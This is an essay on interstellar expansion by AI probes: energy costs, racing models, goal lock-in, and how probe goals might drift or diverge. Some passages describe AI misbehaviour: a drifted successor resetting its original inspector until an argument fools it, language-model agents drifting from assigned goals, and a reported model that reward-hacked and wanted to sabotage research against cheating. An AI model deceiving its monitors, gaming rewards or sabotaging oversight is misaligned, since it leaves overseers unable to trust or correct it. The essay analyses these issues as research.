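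| Share of mass made into probes, *f* | *γ* | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.436c |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.866c |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.995c |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99995c |

A civilisation that wants to reach a whole sphere of galaxies as soon as possible should send slower probes to the nearer ones, so that all arrive together and it wastes no energy on early arrivals. Sandberg calculates that it should make about 27 per cent of its mass into probes, for a *γ* of 3.7. But he lost a factor of two in the last step. His energy formula gives 4/(3π), or about 42 per cent, so his *γ* is too high and overstates the energy needed.

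Even at a *γ* of 3.7, the mass of one solar system would send about 54,000 tonnes of probe to each of 10^22 stars. (Sandberg prints a tenth of that, which doesn't follow from his other numbers.) A probe must also carry fuel for braking. With a perfect engine that turns mass into light, a 500-tonne payload needs a probe of about 3,600 tonnes, so each star could receive 15 such probes. With a fusion rocket, the probe would have to weigh 17 million times as much as its payload, which limits the payload to about 3 kilograms per star.

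Racing probes would gain from going faster than that, but only up to a point. Over 10 billion light years, a probe with a *γ* of 11,000 arrives only about 40 years after light would. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that it takes about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, so stopping to gather energy for more speed would lose more time than it saved. Sending 500 tonnes to every reachable star at that speed, with fuel for braking, would use up about 600,000 solar masses out of 10^22 stars. Dust and gas would probably limit probes to lower speeds. Interstellar hydrogen alone would heat the front of a probe travelling at 0.87c with 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth.

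Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion takes a very small part of the resources it can reach. He names two exceptions. A civilisation may need enormous numbers of probes if the route is so dangerous that most are lost. Rivals who have all reached the speed limit may also launch extra probes in the hope that one of theirs arrives first.

### Racing with numbers instead of speed

The cryptographer Wei Dai has argued that the lottery-ticket case could be the normal one. In the LessWrong discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, he disputed the idea that a group can keep its share of resources by copying its rivals, as Shulman's Eudaimonians try to do. He thought Hanson had shown that space colonisation is closer to a tragedy of the commons, in which copying preserves the shares but ruins the shared resource. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI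 safety researcher, replied that a civilisation could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed with a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more resources would not help. He said he had not looked into this closely.

Dai answered with a passage written by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, the energy needed grows without limit near the speed of light, so uncoordinated racers would have to turn almost all their mass into propulsion. The first claim is true, but the second does not follow. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times the energy and saves 91 million years over 10 billion light years, which is well worth having in a race for the same galaxy. Each additional nine in the speed roughly triples the energy and saves only a tenth as much time as the one before. Another participant made the same objection without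 the numbers, and Dai accepted that the passage was not conclusive.

He then moved the argument from speed to numbers. In his toy model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by sending ships. Each one's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If player A spends *a* and player B spends *b*, A ends up with:

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

When both spend 0.25 of a galaxy, neither can do better by changing its spending alone. Together they use up half of the first galaxy and split the second evenly, so each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If both had spent almost nothing, each would have had almost a whole galaxy.

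The share lost depends on the size of the prize relative to what the players already hold. If the prize were 1,000 galaxies, each player would use up everything it had, but that would be only one galaxy in 1,001. If the players advance in small steps, with each prize no bigger than what they already hold, they waste half the value of every prize. Long hops therefore limit both the waste and the number of generations. Dai suggested that direct launches might stop being competitive beyond about ten times the average distance between galaxies, which would leave intermediate colonies with new targets to fight over.

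The model also assumes that extra ships always win a larger share. They might not if the first small probe to arrive could hold a system against later ones, as Sandberg assumes. He reasons that a defender could destroy the system's resources before losing them, which would make invading pointless for anyone who wanted those resources.

A later participant, probably the philosopher Toby Ord, had once agreed with Hanson that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the Galaxy's resources, but now put the chance of this at about 30 per cent. He pointed out that Hanson never estimates what fraction of the resources the race to settle would destroy, and that Hanson's papers are compatible with less than a millionth. He also doubted that colonists would evolve into Locusts, because they could probably reach every star in the Galaxy in one or two hops, though he saw more risk of this in settlement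 between galaxies. Overall, he thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing space settlement, likewise calls the scale of the waste "pretty unclear" and asks how quickly anyone could harvest most of a star's energy. Racers who could only collect starlight would waste little, because the Sun's light carries away only about 14 billionths of its mass in the 210,000 years that Hanson's example wave takes to cross the Galaxy. Dai raised the possibility of feeding stars to small black holes, which would convert the stars' mass directly to energy. Racers who could do that quickly could burn far more.

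## Could an expanding AI keep one set of goals?

Shulman's Eudaimonians can race to expand as Locusts do and lose almost nothing, provided their probes still want to create good lives when the race ends billions of years later. Error-correcting codes could keep a blueprint unchanged for that long. Goals are harder to protect, because an intelligent probe learns from what it encounters, redesigns its own equipment, and has to interpret its instructions in places its builders never imagined.

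### Code, goals and coordination

Two probes can have identical code but different goals, or identical goals but fail to coordinate. Their code is identical if their blueprints match bit for bit, and their goals are identical if both would rank every possible outcome in the same order. They are coordinated if their actions fit together, so that, for example, they do not both send a seed to the same star.

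| Pair of probes | Code | Goals | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run the program "maximise the resources I control" | identical | different | rivalry |
| One has rewritten its mining program to work on ice, and has kept its aims | different | identical | cooperation is easy |
| Both want every star settled, and both send a seed to the same one | identical | identical | uncoordinated |
| They come from two civilisations that respect an agreed border | different | different | coordinated |

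Neighbouring colonies that fail to coordinate waste seeds, but they can usually prevent this by exchanging messages or by following a rule in the blueprint, such as leaving each empty star to the nearest colony. A difference in goals is more serious, because communication cannot make opposed goals agree. Error-correcting codes can protect a probe's code from copying errors, but they do not stop goals from diverging in other ways.

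### Keeping the original mind

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest case that goals could last. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, would allow people to preserve a complicated set of values exactly and to build institutions that pursued those values competently for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

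They defined a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remained likely afterwards. The definition allows for change, so probes that behaved differently at every star could still count as locked in if their final aims were predictable.

Human institutions drift because their founders die, cannot choose what their successors will value, and leave texts that later generations reinterpret. The philosopher William MacAskill summarised how AGI could remove these obstacles in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagined a power that dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

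1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by making all police and military robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later AGIs, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

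He compared the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Storing the whole mind matters because nobody knows whether an AGI's goals would be stored in one part of its network. If they were, an error-correcting code could protect that small part while the rest of the mind learned freely. If they were spread throughout the network, a complete copy would still contain them.

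The argument requires that the first AGI have the goal its makers intended and that the institution be strong enough that nobody can overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allowed that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could still end the institution. MacAskill thought that a single country could use the method at home, and that two powers could bind themselves to a treaty if they understood each other's AIs well enough to verify compliance. He guessed that events this century would remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with a co-author in 2026, repeats that values, institutions and shares of resources might become fixed this century.

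MacAskill also argued that a government need not start out permanent. If it can secure itself for 10 years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more, it has reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods add up to 1.3 million years. But if each had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the government would have a 16 per cent chance of losing control by then, and would be certain to lose it eventually unless the risk per period kept shrinking. A government on one planet may well manage that, but it is harder for an expanding civilisation, which keeps adding places where something can go wrong.

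An expanding AI does have the advantage that it can store its original goals in every probe's memory, so a colony on the far side of the Galaxy can consult them without waiting for an answer from home.

Checking against the original also stops small changes from adding up. Suppose an inspector could measure the distance between two minds' goals, which nobody can do yet, and would miss any difference smaller than one unit. If each probe compared its offspring only with itself, a lineage could end up 20,000 units from its starting point after 20,000 generations, or about 141 units if the changes went in random directions. If each probe compared its offspring with the stored original, no generation would be more than one unit away from it. Wiley's intelligent parents would overlook a gradual change because they shared it, but a mind that had been inactive since launch would not share it.

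Builders would have to set up safeguards for the AI's goals before the first launch. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball that rolls unpredictably until it settles in a slot. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, uses a golf ball that wanders until it drops into a hole. In both comparisons, goals drift for a long time and then stop changing. But if the colonies of an expanding civilisation drift separately before fixing their goals, they will fix different ones, and their safeguards will then preserve those differences.

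The method also depends on the original's judgement. Tomasik notes that a less intelligent system has difficulty verifying a more intelligent one, and a mind from the first launch might have to inspect a successor with a million years of additional science. The successor would also run the inspection, so if its goals had drifted, it could reload the original repeatedly, try a new argument each time and erase the failures. If each argument had a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the original, a million attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Builders could run the original on hardware that the successor cannot reset and put the original in charge of the launch equipment, but the successor would still maintain the hardware.

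### Learning

As a probe learns, it accumulates records and may alter its own weights. If it passes the records and altered weights to its offspring, the copier will reproduce them as faithfully as the rest of the blueprint, and checks for damaged bits will not flag them.

Experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have looked at something similar on a tiny scale. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and measured how far their behaviour departed from a neutral baseline when their surroundings offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to an end. The agents worked through records of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All of them drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and something in it pushed against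 the goal. One cause seemed to be that the agents increasingly continued the patterns in the record as it grew.

The test with an intermediate goal resembles Shulman's plan to race first and create good lives afterwards.

Newer models have drifted less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when those models started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. Similarly, a probe built from a perfect copy of its parent's blueprint could pick up its parent's drift by reading its logs. The experiments are evidence that drift can pass between agents through records alone, but they give little idea of how fast this would happen in probes, whose goals would presumably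 have a firmer basis than a written instruction.

The obvious safeguard is to start every new probe from the original weights and reset working minds at intervals. But a reset also erases what the lineage has learned about dust, ores and hostile neighbours. Colonies would want to keep that knowledge in records, and the trading agents picked up their drift through such records. Passing on only measurements and engineering data would leave less room for drift, though a mind that had already drifted might choose what to include.

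### Redesign

A colony may also build its offspring differently because the local rock lacks some element or because it has found a better design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, considers an AI that rewrites itself a billion times without proving each change correct. Each rewrite has an independent chance of going wrong, so he regards eventual failure as guaranteed. If that chance is one in a billion, the AI has a 37 per cent chance of keeping its goals through all the rewrites. If it is one in 100 million, the AI has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of keeping them.

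To prevent goal drift, Yudkowsky proposes an AI that proves each change safe before making it. Tomasik doubts this is feasible because AGI will most likely be built from learned networks that people often cannot interpret, and competition may push AIs to improve themselves quickly even if that makes them less reliable. He adds that digital minds are far easier to edit than brains, so AGI's goals might drift faster than humans' have unless there is a vigorous effort to prevent it.

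Yudkowsky's calculation treats every failure as permanent. But a colony that kept the original version could restore it after noticing a bad rewrite, so the rewrite would last only if every later check missed it too. If the checks are independent, a bad rewrite is much less likely to last.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that digital minds would have stable values. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software is also immortal, and it "consistently rots". He also saw good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module.

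The bits of an old program do not decay, but the program stops working when the operating systems and devices around it change. A probe's program would keep running if the probe built the same hardware from the same blueprint at every star, but it could fail once a colony built different hardware.

One participant in *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that an AI with the right goals could design a successor with so much error correction that its copies would suffer practically no corruption before the end of the universe. Another replied that this credited error-correcting codes with "a magical quality" that does not extend "across levels of abstraction". The objection is right about error-correcting codes. A decoder can repair a damaged block by replacing it with the nearest valid one, but nobody has a list of valid behaviours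 for a mind on unfamiliar hardware. A colony could compare the new mind's decisions with the original's on a set of test cases, but this would cover only the cases that someone had thought to include.

Redesign would become rarer if technology stopped improving. Hanson assumed this for the frontier, and MacAskill expects it once a civilisation has made nearly every possible discovery. Builders could then give each probe a library of tested designs for different kinds of planetary system, and a colony would have to improvise only where the library had nothing suitable.

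### Interpretation

Suppose the goal is to protect humans and help them flourish. The settlers at one star stay much as they are, while those at another redesign themselves for a million years until they have little in common with their ancestors. The blueprint does not specify whether the altered settlers still count as human. Two probes with identical code but different experience could reach different answers, and each might conclude that the other had abandoned the goal.

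The stored original was meant for such cases, and it has an advantage over any human court because two copies, given the same question and evidence, can return exactly the same ruling. But colonies would bring it different evidence, and each would build up its own precedents. Neighbours could compare rulings, although news of a disagreement would take 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

The home civilization could also send rulings to its colonies. MacAskill mentions that small spacecraft could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, and Shulman's shortest version of the Eudaimonian plan was an order to obey later messages. This keeps the colonies' goals the same as long as the goals at home don't change. If they do, new instructions may conflict with the mind the makers sent with the probe, so the builders would have to decide before launch which takes precedence.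 Obeying the messages would spread any drift at home to the colonies, while following the original mind would mean that the colonies could never benefit from anything their makers learn about right and wrong.

A goal precise enough to need no interpretation, such as making as many copies as possible of one specified object, would avoid most of this, but few builders would want such a goal.

### Deliberate change

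A copy might also change its goals on purpose, though the standard argument is that it would not. Steve Omohundro, whom Tomasik quotes, imagined an agent that loves books and learns that someone could alter it to enjoy burning them. By its present standards that would be a disaster, so it would go to great lengths to protect its goals. By the same reasoning, every faithful probe has a motive to guard its own blueprint.

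Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might still change its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, to help it cooperate, bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail. The change would help only if other agents could see at least part of the function. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence.

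Suppose a star system is worth 100 to the colony that owns it, and a rival threatens to wreck it unless the colony hands over half. Refusing leaves the colony with nothing, and giving in leaves it with 50. A colony that cares only about resources will give in, and the rival knows this. But if the colony first rewrites its goals so that it would rather see the system wrecked than surrender any of it, and the rival can see the change, the threat is pointless and the colony keeps all 100. The rewrite therefore serves the colony's original goal. The colony's offspring then inherit a goal that no longer matches anyone else's, and a checksum won't detect the change, because the colony made it deliberately and calculated new check bits.

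A colony that changed its goals to deter a rival could reload the stored original once the danger had passed. But a rival that knew about the stored original would expect this and make the threat anyway, so the change deters the rival only if it is irreversible. In a galaxy with hostile neighbours, a colony may therefore have to give up the stored original, its best safeguard against drift, to bargain well. A treaty, or a separate weapon that fires automatically, might give the same protection without changing the colony's goals.

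Where people or digital copies of people govern the colonies, MacAskill expects that many will be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences directly. A zealot might make himself unable to doubt his religion, or a party loyalist might make her loyalty irrevocable. Some of these preferences would be self-sustaining, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. A colony that did this would drift from its original goals once and never return to them.

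### Capture

A rival could also capture a colony, by force or by hacking its computers, and install its own goals. The colony's error correction would then preserve those goals. Storing copies of the original goals in many places, as MacAskill suggests, protects them against destruction, but a captor that controls every copy can overwrite them all.

Capture is more dangerous if every probe runs the same software, because an attack or persuasive argument that works at one star will work at all of them. It can also spread by radio, faster than any probe can travel. Giving each lineage different software would limit the damage, but it would require the kind of redesign that puts the probes' goals at risk.

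If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill also thinks possible, the first division of the stars would be close to final, apart from trade and gifts. That would prevent capture, but it would protect colonies whose goals had already drifted as well as those whose goals had not. Hanson, in his review, doubted that even a power that fully controlled the Earth's civilisation could fix its values for ever, because it would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years.

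### Two copies that both say "I"

All these changes happen after launch. Self-referring goals can make rivals of two perfect copies that have not changed at all.

Suppose two probes, A and B, start up at different stars from the same blueprint, which contains the goal "maximise the resources I control". This goal can't rank outcomes until we know which probe "I" refers to. It refers to A in one machine and B in the other, so the two copies can rank the same outcomes differently. The table compares this goal with "maximise the resources that all copies control".

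| Outcome | A's score, "I" | B's score, "I" | Score for both, "all copies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls 5 stars, B controls 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A controls 1 star, B controls 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A and B control 4 each | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With the self-referring goal, A tries to bring about the outcome in the top row and B the one in the middle row. With the shared goal, both prefer the bottom row, and neither cares which of them owns a particular star. Goals that refer to "here" or "now" cause the same problem, because copies that care most about what happens near them, or soon, care about different places and times.

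In Wei Dai's toy model of a race for a second galaxy, two copies with the self-referring goal would together waste half a galaxy, while copies with the shared goal would waste almost nothing.

Identical copies can limit their spending on the race in a way that strangers can't. If both run the same program in the same situation, each can expect the other to reach the same decision. When two players in Dai's model spend the same amount *s*, each ends up with 1 − *s*, so a copy that reasons this way spends as little as it can. The reasoning weakens as the copies' experiences diverge, and a copy with a head start is not in the same situation as the other. It also fails if an outsider joins the race.

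The result can also depend on what "I" means in a probe's goals. If it means any machine that runs the probe's program, the copies are allies. If it means one particular machine, a probe has a reason not to reproduce, because its offspring would compete with it as soon as they started up. If it means the probe's own lineage, parent and offspring cooperate while distant cousins compete. Hanson's colonists with the fixed goal of leading the race fit this last case if they want their own line to lead.

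Builders who wrote the goal themselves could choose its wording, but it is less clear which kind of goal would emerge in an AI trained on examples. Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, wrote in an online comment that training several agents together would plausibly push them towards self-referring goals. Training one agent on a task too long for a single session might do the opposite, because its success depends on what later instances of it do. He also cited a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then wanted to sabotage research against such cheating, so that future instances of itself could collect reward easily. He took this as mild evidence that the model's goal extended beyond the instance doing the work. This is only one case, and a model with a goal that refers to "my lineage" would also have reason to help later copies of itself.

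### When self-interest would spread

A probe that switched from a shared goal to a selfish one would matter much more if it left extra descendants. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepted that AIs' values might drift much less than people's if they were kept in small, redundant and well-insulated modules. He still expected competition and shifts in influence to change which values prevailed.

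Some selfish variants would drop out of the expansion, because a probe that values only what its own machine controls will hoard resources or launch servants that don't carry its program. If the colonies around such a probe can defend themselves, the expansion loses only one star system.

Other variants would be neutral, meaning they leave as many successors as the original. Suppose that in each generation one colony in a million stops caring about the shared goal and starts caring about its lineage. After 20,000 generations, about 2 per cent of colonies would have changed. With hops of 1,000 light years there would be only 100 generations, and about 1 in 10,000 colonies would have changed. The builders would lose only that share of the Galaxy. Shulman's Eudaimonians would lose territory in this way, because selfish and faithful probes behave alike during the race.

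A selfish variant can spread if the faithful probes leave each star to the nearest colony. Suppose a claim-jumping variant, which also takes stars nearer to other colonies, leaves 10 per cent more successors per generation. If one frontier colony in a billion is a claim-jumper, its descendants will be as numerous as the rest after about 217 generations. With hops of 5 light years, that takes less than 1,100 light years of expansion. With hops of 1,000 light years, the Galaxy has room for only 100 generations, and claim-jumpers would reach only about 1 in 73,000. They would probably do worse than this, because more and more of their neighbours would be their own relatives, who also jump claims.

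Safeguards against drift can slow a lineage's expansion. If checking each new probe against the original delayed every launch by a year, a lineage that skipped the check would spread about 0.5 per cent faster on hops of 100 light years, and would be some 470 light years ahead after crossing the Galaxy. The lineages least protected against drift would then lead the expansion. Builders could avoid this by running the check while the factory is still assembling its seeds, so that it doesn't delay the launch.

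## Preventing competition by central control, defence or staying home

Lineages that drop a safeguard that uses time or resources can outcompete those that keep it, so builders also need another way to stop such variants from winning if they arise. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers but tended to win fights over territory because their land supported more people. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves.

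Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack could prevent such a future, though none is sure to. A civilisation could also avoid the problem by never sending probes to other stars.

### A single authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2004 paper on human evolution that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything people care about, even while intelligent life flourished. In one of his extreme examples, digital minds lose consciousness because it does not help them compete. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a coordinated policy to change which traits help their carriers leave the most descendants.

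Such a policy needs a single decision-maker at the highest level, without rivals, which Bostrom calls a singleton. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an artificial intelligence that nobody could challenge. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) noted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but argued that a good one would solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

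A singleton could suppress a variant without catching every member. Suppose claim-jumping colonies leave 10 per cent more successors than colonies that respect their neighbours' claims. If the singleton catches one claim-jumper in ten and destroys all its seeds, claim-jumpers average 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as many successors as the other colonies, so their share of the population slowly declines. In general, the share of a variant that leaves *s* times as many successors declines if the singleton catches more than 1 − 1/*s* of its members.

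| Successors compared with a law-abiding colony | Share the authority must catch |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9 per cent |
| 2 times | 50 per cent |
| 10 times | 90 per cent |

These figures assume that the authority can reach the offenders before their seeds leave.

### Orders that have to catch the frontier

In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that no government could prevent competition by central control across interstellar distances. Torres compared such a government to a police force that turns up three weeks after a robbery. A message to the fairly close star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80.

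The astronomer Milan Ćirković objected in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to a longer version of Torres's argument in the journal Futures. He pointed out that the delay depends on how far the colonies have spread. The delay is minutes or hours within the Solar System, and years or decades among the nearest stars, which he compared to the delays in ancient empires. Only a civilisation spread across the Galaxy would face delays of thousands of years.

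Enforcing rules at a moving frontier takes longer than the distance suggests. Suppose a colony 1,000 light years from home breaks the rules and its descendants keep moving outward. News of this takes 1,000 years to reach home, and the order to stop then has to catch up with the descendants.

| Speed of the frontier | Time until a radio order arrives | Distance from home by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.476c | 3,800 years | 2,800 light years |
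| 0.9c | 20,000 years | 19,000 light years |
| 0.99c | 200,000 years | 199,000 light years |

The offenders could also ignore the order. Warships flying at 0.5c would need 62,500 years to catch a frontier moving at 0.476c, and by then they would be almost 31,000 light years from home. Ships no faster than the frontier would never catch it.

The authority has a better chance behind the frontier, where offenders stay put. If a colony *d* light years away starts building forbidden seeds, the news takes *d* years to arrive and warships at 0.5c take another 2*d*. With Freitas's estimate of 1,000 years from landing to first copy, the warships arrive in time if 3*d* is less than 1,000, so the authority can govern a region about 330 light years in radius, with some 600,000 stars. Faster industrial growth shrinks this region. If a colony can put a new system to use in 40 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg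 estimated, the radius falls to 13 light years and the region contains a few dozen stars.

A civilisation could avoid the delay by stationing an enforcer at every star. Many machines would then apply the same rules, and the civilisation's authority would last as long as their goals stayed the same.

Central control works best with rules like those Shulman's Eudaimonians follow, which let everyone expand at full speed and restrict only what colonies do afterwards. A lineage gains little ground by breaking such rules. If the rules instead held law-abiding colonies to half the speed they could reach, a lineage that broke them would move ahead into empty space, where there are no enforcers yet.

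### Forbidding departure

Hanson's model of the frontier leaves out any authority over the colonies, but he has also considered how a civilisation might keep such an authority. A civilisation that wants to remain governed may have to forbid interstellar colonisation, and he expects a conflict between people who accept the ban and people who want to leave. The ban could still allow people to settle the Solar System, where a radio signal from Earth reaches even Neptune in about four hours.

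Enforcing a ban is harder than suppressing claim-jumpers, because catching 99 per cent of offenders is not enough. If one ship escapes and founds a colony able to reproduce, that colony's descendants could fill the Galaxy.

A fast ship would be hard to hide. Freitas's probe burns most of its ten million tonnes of fuel in the first four years. If the exhaust left at 10,000 kilometres a second, roughly the figure for Daedalus, the engine would put out about 200 times as much power as humanity now uses. A small craft with an ordinary rocket could leave unnoticed more easily. But at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, it would take about 75,000 years to travel the distance to the nearest star, and its machinery would have to survive the trip.

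An escape also takes a long time to become irreversible. Freitas's probe would need more than 1,000 years to reach a nearby star and build its first copy, so a pursuer with the same engine could leave centuries later and still arrive in time to stop it. One escape therefore defeats the ban only if nobody notices it or nobody is willing or able to pursue it. But a government that keeps pursuit ships would have to build the kind of machine it forbids, and trust the ships' crews or programs not to settle where they land. It could reduce that risk by making the pursuers unable to replicate.

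The ban also needs an annual chance of failure, whether by a successful escape, a revolution or a repeal, below about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. To have the same chance of lasting a billion years, it needs one below about 7 in 10 billion. Keeping the ban for 1,000 years would be little evidence that a government could meet either standard. Assadi adds that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth stops supporting life, and that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

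A ban also binds only the civilisation that adopts it. Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and Portuguese ships reached its coast some 80 years later. Ćirković similarly argues that if other intelligent species exist or will evolve, a civilisation that stays at home leaves the Galaxy to whichever of them decides to expand, and will be in a weak position when they arrive. Torres assumes that no other species is capable of colonising the universe. If that is true, the objection applies only to species that evolve later.

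Ćirković's other objection is that staying on Earth is dangerous. He cites a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that ends humanity. At that rate, the chance of surviving a billion years would be about 1 in 22,000. This is a strong argument against staying on one planet, but a much weaker one against a ban that allows colonies throughout the Solar System, since no asteroid could destroy them all. A civilisation confined to the Solar System would still have to deal with the ageing Sun.

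The other drawback is the power that enforcement requires. Assadi warns that a world government could become a tyranny, and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable because its citizens would have no foreign country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Hanson has suggested that a government without competitors would decay, as old firms and legal systems seem to. Such decay might eventually end a tyranny, but it would also end the ban.

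### Agreements among equals

Independent colonies might restrain themselves without a ruler. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. States have similarly restrained their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

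Interstellar neighbours would find this harder. Suppose two colonies dispute a star system and agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Both would be better off if the first took 60 per cent of the system without fighting. But the new resources would make the first colony stronger, and the second has no guarantee that it won't come back for the rest. Assadi discusses two possible remedies. The colonies could leave valuables with a third party as security, or jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the deal.

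Assadi doubts that advanced AIs could coordinate easily by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. If the AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may reveal as little about their intentions as a brain scan does about a person's. Code that people can read may also hide what it does. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would appear to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead before two countries counted it as dismantled, but would secretly approve fakes. The winning entry altered the number of bytes being compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass. Probes checking each other's blueprints across 5 light years would face the same problem, with less opportunity to examine the hardware.

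Agreements also work only if the parties would rather not race. Most colonies would accept a deal that let them all expand more slowly and waste less. Shulman's Locusts would not, and Hanson's frontier colonists would be just as hard to persuade if selection had given them a similar goal. The other colonies would have to contain them by force or defend against them.

### When defence is easier than attack

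If attacking a settled star is much harder than defending it, colonies can ignore their rivals and still keep what they hold. Assadi compares such colonies to the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who remained hunter-gatherers because for a long time no farming people could reach them by ship.

Defence does not help a colony win empty stars. Suppose two lineages start 1,000 light years apart, and one sets aside half its resources for its own purposes. With hops of 100 light years, that slows its expansion by about 25 per cent. On the simple geometry of Shulman's race, the faster lineage would close around the slower one and leave it a region roughly 1,700 light years in radius, with tens of millions of stars. With a strong defence, the slower lineage could keep those stars indefinitely and avoid extinction, but selection would still give the faster one nearly all the rest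 of the Galaxy.

Slow starters therefore do best to follow the Eudaimonians' plan, though Assadi notes that people may be unwilling to consume less now for benefits in the far future. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can pass between them. That would make colonies perfectly secure from other groups, but they need an effective defence until then.

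Ćirković argues that defence would prevent competition. He expects defenders to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces, unless the attacker's technology is far superior. Like Sandberg, he thinks desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Attackers would also have easier targets, since about a billion stars would still be unclaimed even if colonies held 99 per cent of the Galaxy's stars.

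These arguments are convincing about plunder, since an attacker that has to use the output of two systems to capture one ends up worse off. They are less convincing about an attacker that only wants to eliminate a rival, because it doesn't have to land, occupy anything or carry fuel for braking. A 1,000-tonne probe that hits its target at 12 per cent of the speed of light releases about as much energy as 150,000 megatons of TNT, dozens of times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

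Even so, defenders who saw an attack launched from 5 light years away would have up to 37 years' warning. In that time, changing a small asteroid's speed by one metre a second would move a factory on it more than a million kilometres from its expected position. A planet cannot be moved out of the way, so a colony spread over thousands of small bodies would be much harder to destroy than one on a planet. A projectile that could steer would reduce this advantage.

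### Would separated colonies fight?

Torres and Ćirković disagree about whether such attacks would happen. In Nautilus, Torres argued that colonies would grow apart as different environments produced different species, people redesigned their bodies and minds, and each settlement developed its own language, religion and politics. In time, colonies might be unable to understand one another and might even doubt that the others were conscious.

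Distrust could then lead to war between colonies that all wanted peace. If one colony builds weapons in case its neighbour attacks, the neighbour can't tell whether they are for defence, so it builds more, which alarms the first colony in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The dilemma is milder if colonies can defend themselves with weapons that are useless for attack, such as interceptors that never leave their own system. But any colony that launches seeds to other stars can also bombard those systems.

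On Earth, governments settle most such fears between individuals, and nuclear powers have deterred one another by threatening retaliation. Torres thought neither would work between the stars. A government would be too slow, and among billions of species the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. An attacker could make itself harder to identify by launching from an empty system. Colonies would then have a reason to attack a neighbour that might become dangerous before it attacked them.

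Ćirković replied that Torres was projecting human instincts onto beings that would not have them. He argued that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that a civilisation of digital minds would leave them behind. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks other causes of war would dominate.

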